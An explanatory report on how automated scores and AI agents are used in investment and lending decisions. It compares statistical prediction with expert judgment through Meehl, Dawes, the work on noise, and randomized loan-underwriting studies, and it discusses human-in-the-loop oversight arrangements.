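# Human judgment and automated scoring in high-stakes investment decisions

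## What is automated investment scoring, and where can a person stand in it?

An *automated score* is a number or ranking that software gives to an investment, or to a person or company applying for money. Lenders use scores to approve loans and set interest rates. Venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young private companies, use them to choose which founders to meet, and fund managers use them to pick shares. In some firms, a person considers the score and then decides. In others, the score alone determines the decision, and nobody reviews the case before the money is transferred.

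The main attraction of automated scoring is *reach*, the number of opportunities a decision process can examine with given time and staff. Divya Nettimi runs a $2 billion hedge fund, a private fund for institutions and wealthy clients. Bloomberg's *Fleet of AI Bots Will Supercharge Hedge Fund Power, Nettimi Says* (2026) reports that she can imagine a fleet of software agents helping an analyst who used to cover 20 stocks cover 200. That is a forecast, not a measurement, but the direction is fairly clear. The drawback is that nobody studies most of the cases closely, and close study sometimes reveals information that isn't in any data file.

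### One investment, step by step

Suppose a fund wants to back small private companies, and one candidate sells booking software to dentists.

The fund first has to learn that the company exists. This is *sourcing*, and software can do it by combining data from company registers, job advertisements and web traffic. In listed markets, where the companies are already known, the fund looks instead for a signal, a pattern in the data that may predict prices. AlphaGPT, a system at the hedge fund manager Man Group, proposes signals, writes the code and tests them on past data before any person sees the output, according to AI Street's *Inside Man Group's AlphaGPT*. The ideas then go through the same research process and investment committee as ideas from staff.

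In *screening*, the software ranks a thousand companies and the partners look at the top hundred. Errors at this step are hard to notice. If the dental company ranks 140th, nobody writes a memo about it or learns what the fund missed.

If a company is shortlisted, *detailed investigation* begins, and someone reads the accounts, rings customers and meets the founders. Software mostly does preparatory work at this stage. A Man Group executive told the futures industry body FIA that the firm uses AI agents to reduce the material on each company to a small set of key questions, which cuts the time for this kind of analysis by 80%. *AIA Labs*, the web page of the AI laboratory at Bridgewater, a large hedge fund firm, describes a "Pocket Analyst" that lets the firm's investors finish hours of exploratory research in minutes.

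The next step is the *decision*. A cut-off can turn the score directly into a yes or a no, or a committee can consider the score alongside the investigator's memo. *Sizing* follows, and it requires more information from the score than the earlier steps do. A ranking shows that the dental company looks better than its rival, but the fund needs the probability of success to choose between $200,000 and $2 million or to set the interest rate on a loan.

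*Monitoring* begins once the money is invested. The software recalculates the score as new financial statements arrive, and a falling score can prompt a phone call or a sale. Private individuals now do this too. Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* describes a retail investor whose AI agent checks his open positions each day before the market closes.

### Points, trained models and agents

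The simplest score is a fixed points formula. A lender might give two points for three years of profit and one for low debt, subtract two for a missed payment, and lend to anyone with two points or more. People choose the factors and the weights, and anyone can check the result by hand. Bridgewater worked for decades with a related but far more elaborate method, an "expert system" in which computers apply its investors' own understanding of cause and effect.

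A machine-learning model gets its weights from data. Developers give an algorithm records of past cases and their outcomes, and the algorithm adjusts the weights until the model's predictions fit those outcomes as closely as possible. Upstart, an American company whose models more than 100 banks and credit unions use for consumer loans, had over 100 million repayment events in its training data by the end of 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Such a model can find combinations of factors that no credit officer would think to write down. But after a *regime change*, a shift in conditions that makes past data a poor guide, its weights still reflect the old conditions.

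A language-model agent can use a company's accounts, contracts and press coverage to write a recommendation that reads much like an analyst's memo. A language model is software that produces text after training on very large amounts of it, and an agent is such a model equipped to carry out a task in many steps, including searches and calculations. Unlike a bare score such as 0.37, the memo contains reasoning that a reviewer can dispute.

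Testing an agent is harder, because the model was trained on text about the past. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, the finance professor Michael Sury describes a student project at the University of Texas in which a language-model strategy "predicted" the chipmaker Nvidia's 2023 rise almost perfectly. When the class tested it on a period just after the model's training data ended, its performance collapsed.

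Firms can also combine these methods. Sury's students use language models to score the tone of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with analysts, and to look for contradictions between the prepared remarks and the answers to questions. They can then test the scores statistically like any other data. This turns some *soft information*, which is difficult to record as data and compare across cases, into *hard information*, which people can record and compare. For example, a finance chief's evasiveness, once only an analyst's impression, can now be scored. But a model can score only what somebody wrote down or taped. If the dental company's file shows a lawsuit that was really caused by a falling-out between brothers-in-law, a partner may learn the cause over lunch, but the model has only the file.

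### A worked example

Say the fund's software scores 1,000 companies, of which 50 would succeed if somebody backed them. The fund backs the 50 with the highest scores, and 10 of those succeed.

| | Would succeed | Would fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backed | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Turned down | 40 | 910 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The *base rate*, the share of all cases that succeed, is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. *Precision*, the share of selected cases that succeed, is 10 in 50, or 20%. So companies selected by the score succeed four times as often as companies picked at random, but the score misses 40 of the 50 successful companies.

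Without software, the partners have time to study 100 companies a year. If they take companies in the order they arrive, about 5 of the eventual successes will be among those 100, and even partners who never made a mistake would find only those 5. The software finds 10, despite its much lower precision, because it scores every company. The fund could also use the software only to choose which 100 companies the partners study. If the 100 highest-scoring companies include 15 eventual successes, the partners could find up to 15 instead of 5.

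Whether 10 successes and 40 failures is a good result depends on the payoffs. A venture fund can accept that result if one success returns many times the stake. But a lender that earns 10 cents per dollar on a good loan and loses 50 cents on a bad one needs five out of six loans to be good just to break even.

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If the software gave each of the 50 backed companies a 20% chance, it was well calibrated, since 10 succeeded. If it gave each a 40% chance instead, the fund would have picked the same companies with the same precision, but would probably have put too much money into them.

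The fund learns what happened to the 50 companies it backed, but not that 40 of the others in the table would have succeeded, except where another investor funded them. This is the problem of *selective labels*, where outcomes are often known only for the cases that somebody funded. The fund can calculate its precision but not the base rate, and a new model trained on its records will have little evidence about the kind of company the old one screened out. Selective labels also make it harder to compare people with software, because when a partner vetoes a company that the software ranked highly, there is usually no outcome to show which was right.

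Lenders can fill part of the gap. In late 2025, Upstart matched its past applicants to similar loans they had taken elsewhere and added those loans to its training data. Upstart reported that accuracy improved more than 100 times as much on loans it had not previously won as on other loans. The ratio could be that large because accuracy on the other loans barely improved, so we can't infer from it how accurate the model became. But it suggests that the model had been weakest where Upstart had no outcomes of its own. Outcomes are still missing for applicants whom every lender refused.

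### Where the person stands

A person can make each decision, with software as an assistant. Hedgeweek describes a group of new hedge funds in which software agents screen companies, analyse earnings and recommend investments, and human portfolio managers decide.

A person can instead approve each decision that software proposes. Sury reports, without giving a source, that a portfolio manager must sign off on any trade Bridgewater's system suggests. Bridgewater's own page does not rule out a looser arrangement, since it allows for using AI tools "directly for investment and asset allocation decisions". Poesis, a Californian manager with 10 employees, is a better-supported example. Its AI agents do the research and propose trades, while the investment team sets the risk framework and approves every trade before execution, according to *Goldman Sachs and Capital Group Veterans Will Open Poesis's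 AI-Run Equity Strategy* (2026). Poesis holds 80 to 100 large American stocks and aims to keep each for about three years, so its staff have relatively few trades to review. Making decisions and approving them are both forms of *human in the loop*, in which nothing happens until a person acts. A human decision that departs from the automated recommendation is an *override*.

With a *human on the loop*, the software decides while a person watches and can stop it. In 2024, for example, Bridgewater opened a fund with almost $2 billion that bases its decisions mainly on machine learning, as Basak (2024) reported in *Bridgewater starts $2 billion fund that uses machine learning for decision-making*. People help with risk management, data and the execution of trades. The Wealth Advisor's earlier summary of the plan mentions a manual "kill switch". The likeliest way to reconcile this with Sury's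 account is that the sign-off applies to tools that assist Bridgewater's human managers, and the kill switch to the fund that the machine runs.

People can also set the limits in advance and then step back. The rating agency KBRA notes that banks lending through Upstart use its credit model but originate loans under their own underwriting standards. The number of loans explains why people step back. The platform originated 574,089 loans in the third quarter of 2026, more than 6,000 a day, and Upstart (2026) reports that more than 90% of loans are fully automated, with no human intervention on its part. The rest could still come to some 600 loans a day. A related arrangement is *deferral*, a rule by which the software passes certain cases to a person instead of deciding them.

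Last, a person can audit the scoring afterwards. Sury writes that individual trading desks at the hedge fund D.E. Shaw build their own AI tools, while a central team enforces rules on their use and requires a log of the prompts. The log makes an audit possible, but someone still has to review it.

### What makes a decision high-stakes

The first test of whether a decision is high-stakes is the size of the possible loss relative to what the investor can bear. Irreversibility matters as much. A fund that regrets buying a large listed stock can usually sell it the same day, though perhaps at a loss, but one that regrets its stake in the dental company may have to wait years for a buyer. The third test is the effect on people other than the investor, such as the founder who cannot hire or the family that does not get the car loan. This effect is one reason lenders have legal duties to applicants.

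A single consumer loan looks low-stakes on the first test. Upstart's 574,089 loans totaled $4.1 billion, or about $7,100 each, which is too little for one default to threaten a bank. But one model scored them all, so a flaw in it would recur across the whole portfolio. Adopting the model is therefore a large decision even where each loan is small for the lender, and the loan may still be large for the borrower.

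Lending also belongs in a discussion of investment because a lender, like any investor, commits capital now in return for an uncertain payment later. Its outcomes are better measured than those of any other kind of investment. Each loan has a repayment schedule that the borrower either meets or misses, and a large lender sees many thousands of results within a few years, while a venture fund may wait a decade for a few dozen.

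Lenders can also check results against their own forecasts. In a 2026 filing, Upstart listed groups of personal loans that it expected to return less than it had targeted when it made them, including those from the second quarter of 2023 through the first quarter of 2024. In its annual report, Upstart reported that recent loans were beating US government bonds by about seven percentage points. Both statements cover some of the same loans, which can beat government bonds and still miss their target. Even good data therefore don't settle what a score should be compared with.

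### How far firms had delegated by late 2026

The consultancy Mercer surveyed 131 asset managers in February 2026 and found that 55% used AI in at least one strategy's investment process. Another 27% were running pilots, and 18% had not integrated AI at all (Mercer, *AI is boosting asset managers’ investment operations*, 2026). The 55% figure is the most quoted one for asset managers and appears in trade press articles such as The Daily Upside's *From Research Assistant to Portfolio Manager*.

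The 55% measures use of AI, but only 5% of firms gave it autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over recommendations or trades. (Mercer's companion article, *Moving Beyond the AI Pitch*, reports 6%.) Firms commonly used AI for research, processing outside data and generating signals, and far fewer used it to construct portfolios or execute trades. Only 8% reported a measurable improvement in returns. Data was named as a barrier by 69%, and regulation by 59%.

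The technology can do more than most managers let it. CFA Institute's *AI in Asset Management* (2026) reports that by October 2026 AI agents could research, build portfolios and trade with limited human intervention, but it calls human oversight essential. A few firms have handed most of the process over to agents. At the hedge fund Abundance, thousands of agents find ideas, pick stocks, set position sizes and execute trades, according to News India Times' *Hedge Fund Launched By Instacart Co-Founder Has AI Call Shots*. An AI agent also manages the exchange-traded fund HIAI. The retail broker Moomoo introduced trading by agents in April 2026 and estimated that they could account for about 20% of its volume by the end of the year.

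Across finance more broadly, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 54% of firms were at least piloting AI for modelling credit risk. It also found that 52% were using AI agents, though more than half of those were still piloting them. The best figures on how much these systems decide alone are older. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), which counted uses of AI rather than firms, found some degree of automated decision-making in 55% of uses. In 24% of those, the software could make a range of decisions but was designed to bring in people for critical or ambiguous ones, which is deferral in practice. Only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous. The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority ran the survey again in 2026, with results due by the end of the year, according to the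 law firm Burges Salmon (2026).

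## Why do statistical scores often beat expert judgment?

Much of the case for automated scoring comes from psychology, where researchers compared experts with formulas on questions such as which students would get good grades. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed these studies in his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He used "clinical prediction" to mean a judgment an expert reaches by thinking a case over, and "statistical prediction" to mean one made by combining the facts of the case using a fixed rule based on past outcomes. In these terms, an investment committee's vote is clinical and a credit score is statistical.

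Meehl counted 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly he chose them. In all but one, the statistical predictions were about as accurate as the experts' or better, according to passages reproduced in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. The exception turned out to contain a statistical mistake, and Grove and Meehl later counted it as a tie in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. Meehl was cautious about generalising because nearly all the studies were about predicting recovery from psychosis, reoffending or success in training.

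One study followed 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk put two numbers, school class rank and an aptitude score, into an equation to predict each student's first-term grades. Counsellors, most of whom had doctorates, made their own predictions from the same two numbers plus further tests, an eight-page form and an interview. The counsellors' predictions correlated with the grades at 0.35 for men and 0.69 for women, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The clerk's predictions correlated at 0.45 and 0.70. The differences could be due to chance, but the counsellors did no better despite spending far more time.

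*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that formulas were clearly better in 46% of those comparisons, experts were clearly better in fewer than 6%, and the two were close in the other 48%. Other analyses of the same studies put the formulas' share of clear wins as low as 33%. Formulas therefore usually did as well as experts or somewhat better, at much lower cost. The studies weren't about investments, and whether the result applies there depends on why it occurs.

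### Crude formulas work too

The formulas could be simple. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave Illinois prisoners one point for each of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one reoffended after release, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) used a crude formula to predict how the psychology faculty at the University of Oregon would later rate its graduate students. He took three facts from each application (test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the college), put them on a common scale and added them up with equal weights. The total had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's own assessments, although the committee's figure is based on only 23 of the 111 students.

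Dawes presented this result alongside four others, one of them from a laboratory exercise in judging ellipses. For the four studies about people, the table shows how closely predictions by the average judge and by several kinds of formula correlated with outcomes.

| What was predicted | Judges | Formula copying the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
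| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Surprisingly, even formulas with random weights beat the judges on average. Dawes and a colleague drew the size of each weight at random but made sure that each factor counted in the right direction, so that better grades, for example, raised the prediction.

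Weights matter less than one might expect because different weightings tend to put cases in a similar order. If two factors, X and Y, are unrelated, a formula that counts X double and one that counts Y double still produce results with a correlation of 0.80. Fitting the weights to a small sample can even do harm, because the best-fitting weights partly reflect chance. Dawes suggested that fitted weights can be expected to beat equal ones only when there are 15 or 20 past cases per factor. The diagnosis study had 861 patients, and fitting clearly helped there. A large consumer lender has more than enough repayment records to fit a complex model, but a venture fund with 30 completed investments and ten factors has too few cases and may do better with a simple points formula.

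Dawes also reported a test on a task similar to investing. Forty-three loan officers judged which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, using five financial ratios they had requested. On average they classified 74% of the firms correctly. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% correctly, and only nine officers beat it. Dawes singled out that ratio after the results were known, so its accuracy may be overstated, but formulas tested on new cases reached about 78%. The bigger weakness is that half the firms in the test failed, while a bank's ordinary borrowers fail much less often. Neither the officers' accuracy nor the ratio's therefore shows how well they would perform on a real loan book.

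### Where experts lose accuracy

The second column of figures in the table shows the results for formulas that copy a judge. A researcher fits each formula to the judge's past predictions and ignores the actual outcomes, so the formula contains no information that the judge lacks. It still does better than the judge on average in every study listed, most likely because it weights each factor the same way every time, whereas a judge might give grades a lot of weight on Monday and little on Thursday.

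In the original analysis of the loan officers, however, 77% of them beat their own copies. A second researcher rescaled some very skewed ratios, repeated the analysis and found that 72% of the copies beat the officers. So whether a copy beats the officer can depend on how carefully researchers prepare the data.

Dawes argues that experts are good at choosing and assessing the relevant facts but bad at combining them. He cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer. The doctors rated several features of each sample and gave an overall rating of severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined their ratings of the separate features did. Kuncel (2013) likewise concludes from earlier reviews that people collect information effectively but combine it less effectively.

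This suggests that investors could split the work between a person and a formula. A partner who meets the founders of the dental software company could rate the team, the product and the customers' enthusiasm separately, and a formula could add up the ratings. Her impressions would still affect the result, but she would no longer change how much each rating counts from one company to the next.

### Bias and noise

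A longtime customer of a global financial firm once accidentally sent the same application to two of its offices. The offices were supposed to follow the same guidelines but returned very different quotes, and the customer went to a competitor. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues use this episode to introduce *noise*, unwanted variation between judgments of the same case. Noise differs from *bias*, which is the average error, the amount by which judgments are too high or too low overall.

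Both add to the total error, and for one common measure of error the relationship is exact:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between each judgment and the true value. Noise here is the standard deviation of the judgments, which measures how widely they spread around their own average.

Suppose a company is worth $100 million. Professional judges value it at $110 million on average, with a standard deviation of $20 million. In millions, their bias is 10 and their noise is 20, so their mean squared error is 100 + 400 = 500. A crude rule values it at $115 million every time. Its bias is 15, worse than the judges', but it has no noise, so its mean squared error is 225.

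| Method | Bias² | Noise² | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Fixed rule | 225 | 0 | 225 |
| Average of four independent judges | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Average of four judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 | 100 | 250 | 350 |

Several judges together can be as accurate as the rule. Averaging four independent judgments divides noise² by four, because one person's overestimate often offsets another's underestimate. Bias stays the same, since averaging can't remove an error that everybody shares. The total error is then 200, slightly lower than the rule's.

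But this requires the judges' errors to be independent. If their errors have a correlation of *r*, the noise² of an average of *n* judges is 400 × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*). With four judges and a correlation of 0.5, that is 250, and the total error rises to 350. Adding more judges hardly helps, since even a thousand would have a total error of about 300. In this example, four judges do worse than the rule once the correlation is just over 0.08.

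Correlations of that size are easy to produce. Olivier Sibony, who co-wrote *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment*, describes a meeting in which the boss gives her estimate first and everyone else shifts theirs towards it. He therefore recommends in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise* that people make their judgments separately before anyone combines them.

In the example, the rule's error would exceed a single judge's 500 if its bias grew beyond about 22. A regime change could increase the bias that much, and the same mistake would then affect every valuation. Some software is also noisy. A points formula gives the same result whenever the inputs are the same, but language models usually generate text partly at random, so an agent built on one may recommend a company on one run and reject it on the next.

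### How noisy are professional investors?

An organisation can measure noise without knowing the right answers. In a noise audit, several professionals judge the same case separately, and the auditor compares their answers. Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019) quotes Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who wrote the book with Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, describing the calculation. The auditor picks two people at random and divides the difference between their figures by the average of the two.

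The book reports one such audit at an asset management firm, in a passage that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Noise* (2021). The firm asked 42 experienced investors to estimate the fair value of a stock, meaning the price at which they would be indifferent between buying and selling. Each worked from a one-page description with simplified accounts for the past three years and projections for the next two. The median difference between two investors' estimates was 41% (Sibony gives 44% in his interview). In a typical pair whose estimates averaged $100, one investor would have said about $80 and the other about $120, so at a price of $100 the first might want to sell and the second to buy.

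Managers seem to expect far less variation among experts than there is. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports that when Kahneman and his co-authors asked 828 senior executives how much expert judgments would vary, the median answer was 10%. At an insurance company, the audits found variation of 55% among underwriters pricing the same policies and 43% among claims adjusters.

The investor audit covered only one firm, and the investors worked from a one-page summary that left out most of what an analyst would normally look up, which could have made their estimates vary more than usual. Because the audit measured only how much the investors disagreed, it doesn't show which of them were closer to the stock's real value, or whether a formula would have come closer than any of them. It does suggest that the valuation depended heavily on which investor got the file.

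### Why scoring by averages favours a rule

Recht argues that the formulas' success is almost guaranteed by the way researchers keep score. Suppose 1,000 loan applicants have identical files and 20% of them will default. A forecaster has only the file and must state a probability of default, *p*. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with a default counted as 1 and repayment as 0. The average score for this group is

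0.2 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.8 × *p*²

Lower scores are better, and the score is lowest, at 0.16, when *p* = 0.2, the group's actual default rate. A forecast of 0.5 for everyone would score 0.25. A loan officer who forecasts a 10% chance of default for some of these applicants and 30% for others can't improve on 0.16 except by luck, because nothing in the files distinguishes them.

The result doesn't depend on the Brier score. If the lender measures profit instead, the best decision for the group still depends only on its default rate and the payoffs. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that once people agree to judge decisions by their average result, the choice of measure determines the best procedure.

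The argument holds only when there are few possible outcomes, the information is in a form that software can read, and the future resembles the past closely enough for old rates to apply. Recht notes that technology companies constantly retrain their models because accuracy decays, while some medical risk scores stay unchanged for decades. An expert can therefore beat a good rule by knowing something that isn't in the data, or by noticing that conditions have changed.

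### Broken legs

Meehl gave the classic example of a relevant fact missing from the data. A statistical table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will rightly ignore the table, and no statistician would have included a column for broken legs, because they are rare.

Broken-leg cases also occur in investing. A company with excellent accounts may depend on a founder who has just become seriously ill. The dental company, by contrast, looked worse than it was, because its lawsuit was really a family quarrel. Such cases are the best argument for letting a person look at the file, and Meehl accepted that experts could spot them.

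He replied that the experts' exceptions should be counted like any other prediction. When someone says "this one is different", we can record how often that person is right. The standard is quite demanding, because reversing a yes-or-no prediction helps only where the rule is wrong more than half the time. If the rule is right 90% of the time overall, the expert has to find a group of cases in which its error rate is over five times its usual level. If she finds one real broken leg for every three imaginary ones, every four reversals correct one error and create three.

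Some evidence suggests that people see broken legs too often. In a study in Meehl's book, 14 counsellors interviewed college students for up to an hour and predicted their grades. Eleven were less accurate than a two-factor equation, and the other three were more accurate, but not significantly. Counsellors who knew the equation's prediction before making their own also tended to do worse than the equation alone, although that result was only borderline significant. The study is weak evidence about overrides in finance, where the stakes and the available information are different.

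Personal meetings may make the problem worse. Cremieux's *The Holistic Judgment Conceit* describes an experiment in which 132 people responsible for hiring looked at pairs of airline ticketing agents and judged which of the two had received the better performance rating. Some saw only test results for intelligence and conscientiousness, while others also saw a score from an unstructured interview. Those with the interview score were more confident but less accurate, because they gave it too much weight. A founder's pitch is also a kind of interview, and a charming one could lead investors to give too little weight to the company's accounts.

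Experience doesn't necessarily correct this. Dawes points out that people remember the exceptions they got right, and that predictions can be self-fulfilling. A waiter who expects a poor tip may give worse service and get one. Similarly, a venture investor who believes in a founder supplies money, advice and introductions, and may later take the company's success as proof of good judgment.

But counting can't settle every case. A partner who meets only two real broken legs in her career will never have a record long enough to test. When she turns a company down, selective labels usually hide the outcome as well. Meehl's reply therefore works best for an expert who makes exceptions often, and it gives the least guidance on the rarest facts.

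### When can an investor trust experience?

Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors of judgment, while the psychologist Gary Klein studied people such as firefighters, whose quick decisions are often very good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough for certain cues to predict outcomes reliably, and when people have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Feeling confident is not evidence that either condition holds. Firefighters meet both conditions because burning buildings obey the same physics each time and a wrong guess becomes obvious within minutes.

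Venture capital meets both conditions poorly. The cues change as technologies and markets change, so what distinguished a good internet company in 1999 may not distinguish a good AI company now. Feedback is also slow and sparse. Venture investors could still develop skill at narrower tasks with quicker feedback, such as judging whether a founder can recruit good engineers. The sparse record is also a problem for statistical models, which is another reason to consider a simple formula.

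Stock pickers get feedback every day, but it is hard to learn from. Prices move for many reasons, and when enough investors notice a useful cue, they trade on it until it stops working. Suppose a manager really does beat the market by two percentage points a year on average, and her margin has a yearly standard deviation of ten points. She would need about 100 years of results for her average margin to be two standard errors above zero, a usual threshold for ruling out luck. An automated strategy with the same returns would need just as long, although software can be tested on many stocks and past periods at once.

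Lending comes closest to meeting the conditions. In most years, borrowers with low incomes and heavy debts default more often, and missed payments start to appear within months. But a loan officer learns from this only if the bank tells her what happened to her loans, and she rarely hears what happened to the applicants she refused. The regularity also helps a formula, which can be fitted to far more loans than any officer will see. Her most likely advantage is in recurring cues that nobody records, such as how well a shop owner can explain last year's drop in sales.

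## Do automated systems make better loans than loan officers?

A lender can compare its loan officers with software by giving them similar applications and seeing which borrowers repay. One large American car lender did this from 2013. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports that the software's loans were 10.2% more profitable than the loan officers' and 6.8% less likely to default. The borrowers were subprime, meaning they had poor credit records. They paid about 19% interest a year on average, and more than a fifth of the loans defaulted.

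### A lottery between people and software

When someone buys a car on credit in this market, the dealer sends the application to several lenders. At each lender, an underwriter decides whether to bid for the loan and at what interest rate. The lender in the experiment kept its human underwriters when it introduced an automated system, and randomly assigned each application to one or the other with equal probability. According to slides that Jansen and colleagues presented in 2021, about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships were randomly assigned, and about 140,000 became loans.

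The software was fairly simple. It put the borrower's details into an equation whose weights came from a regression, a statistical method that fits weights to past outcomes. The human underwriters followed guidelines that sorted borrowers into risk tiers, each with its own interest rate.

Profit here means the present value of what the lender received, minus the money it put in, as a share of that money. Human-underwritten loans earned 26.4%. The software's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, a relative increase of 10.2%. Their default rate was 1.6 points lower than the human-underwritten loans' rate of about 23.5%. Many loans were still running when the data ended, so the researchers estimated part of the profit. The gap was similar (2.8 points) among loans that had finished.

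The software's loans also carried interest rates 0.44 points higher. Higher rates would normally lead to more defaults, because they raise the monthly payment and may send safer borrowers to another lender. The software's loans defaulted less often despite their higher rates, which suggests that it was better at matching the rate to the risk.

Random assignment also reduces the problem of selective labels, which is that nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done. The lender can still compare the loans that the software and the loan officers made from similar applications. The software underwrote about 49% of the loans, so it didn't get its results by making far fewer loans than the officers. In a conference discussion of the paper, Indarte (2021) pointed out that the missing data on rejected applicants still make it harder to check that the assignment was random.

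### Where the software's advantage arose

The software's advantage was largest among the riskiest borrowers. The table, from the online appendix by Jansen and colleagues, shows how many percentage points more profit the software's loans earned. It groups borrowers by credit score and by debt relative to income.

| | Low credit score | Medium credit score | High credit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High debt | 5.31 | 3.52 | 2.44 |
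| Medium debt | 3.98 | 2.92 | 2.45 |
| Low debt | 2.39 | 1.77 | 2.64 |

In *Rise of the Machines*, loans to even the safest borrowers in the table earned 2.64 points more when software underwrote them than when people did. The abstract describes people and software as performing similarly on low-risk, less complex loans, but on profit that is true only of a narrower group than those borrowers.

The software's profit advantage grew with the complexity of the loan, even after the researchers allowed for the likelihood of default. They defined a complex loan as one whose outcome was hard to predict, judging by the errors a model made on loans from before the experiment. The finding is evidence against the common view that software should handle the routine cases and people the difficult ones.

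Another part of the gap came from a rule that underwriters could exploit. When a loan exceeded 125% of the car's value, the lender required a higher interest rate and placed restrictions on high-risk borrowers. Human-underwritten loans bunched just below that limit, and their borrowers had lower credit scores and more past bankruptcies than borrowers with other human-underwritten loans near it. The software's profit advantage was 7.5 points just below the limit, compared with 2.3 points for other loans near it. Its advantage in defaults within 36 months was also eight points larger just below the limit.

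The underwriters had a reason to behave this way. Indarte notes that they earned an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. Keeping a risky borrower under the limit let them offer a lower rate, which made the bid more likely to win.

The experiment compared software with people paid under a particular scheme, and changing that scheme might narrow the gap. Indarte also asks whether complex loans are easier to manipulate. If they are, the results on complexity may partly reflect incentives rather than people's limited ability to weigh many facts. Noise seems to have been a smaller problem. Interest rates set by people differed more from what the loan's characteristics would predict, but only by about 0.06 standard deviations.

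### What loan officers overlook

*Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2020) looks more closely at how officers use information, with data from a Chinese lender that made unsecured loans to small businesses between 2011 and 2015. Every borrower paid about the same interest rate, so an officer's main decision was how much to lend. The average loan was around 55,000 yuan, or $8,000. Officers saw 70 recorded facts about each borrower and photographs of the business, and could phone the owner, relatives or coworkers. The lender assigned borrowers to officers at random.

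Liu trained a machine-learning model on some of the loans to predict repayment, and used the rest to test a rule that gave larger amounts to the borrowers the model rated more likely to repay. The rule would have raised profit by at least 38%. But no borrower received a loan under this rule, so Liu had to estimate how each would have coped with a larger or smaller loan. This makes the 38% less certain than the car lender's 10.2%.

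To see where the officers went wrong, Liu built another model for each of 28 officers, which predicted that officer's lending from the recorded facts alone. These models resemble Dawes's formulas that copied a judge. They showed that officers used between 25 and 56 variables, while 147 were useful for predicting repayment. (There are more than 70 because each category of a fact, such as each industry, counts as a variable.)

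The officers also combined facts almost linearly, so each fact raised or lowered the loan by about the same amount regardless of the other facts. A linear formula accounted for 83% to 92% of the variation in how officers used the recorded facts, but only 66% in the repayment model's predictions. For example, an officer might know that education and industry both matter but miss that education matters more in some industries than in others.

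Simple linear formulas like Dawes's are safer with small samples, but this lender approved about 14,000 loans a year, enough for a model to learn which combinations of variables matter.

Officers also overreacted to alarming figures, such as a sharp fall in cash flow. These figures did indicate higher risk. Of the borrowers who defaulted, 28.1% had at least one, compared with 15.8% of those who didn't default. But officers reduced the loans by more than the extra risk justified.

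The same figures also helped by prompting officers to gather more soft information. An officer who saw a jump in cash flow could phone the owner to ask why. Liu measured soft information as the part of each decision that the recorded facts couldn't explain, and found that it strongly predicted how the loan turned out. The calls and photographs therefore gave officers information that the model lacked.

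Liu also tried to preserve some of this knowledge by training a model on loans from the officers who were best at gathering soft information. The model gave more weight to recorded facts that tended to go with useful impressions, and it did better than both the officers and the original model. People did not see the software's recommendation before deciding in either Liu's study or the car lender's experiment, so the results apply to replacing officers rather than advising them.

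### Car loans after the pandemic began

Both studies used loans made in fairly stable conditions. Conditions changed sharply during the Covid-19 pandemic, when many people lost their jobs while relief payments and permission to delay repaying debts temporarily raised credit scores. The data on earlier borrowers used to train models contained no examples of that combination.

Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, compared automated and human-underwritten loans for new cars before and after the pandemic began. A simple comparison would be unfair because human underwriters get the harder cases. Many American car lenders use a form of deferral, in which software approves the clearly good applications, rejects the clearly bad ones, and passes the rest to a person.

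Khoei dealt with this by using credit-score thresholds at the finance arms of Nissan and Volkswagen. At Nissan, the share of loans that software underwrote jumped by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. At Volkswagen, it jumped by 20 points at 660 and 24 points at 700. A borrower who scores 719 is much like one who scores 721, so if defaults also jump at the threshold, the likely cause is the underwriting method.

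The size of the effect comes from a division:

effect of automation = difference in default rate at the threshold ÷ difference in automated share at the threshold

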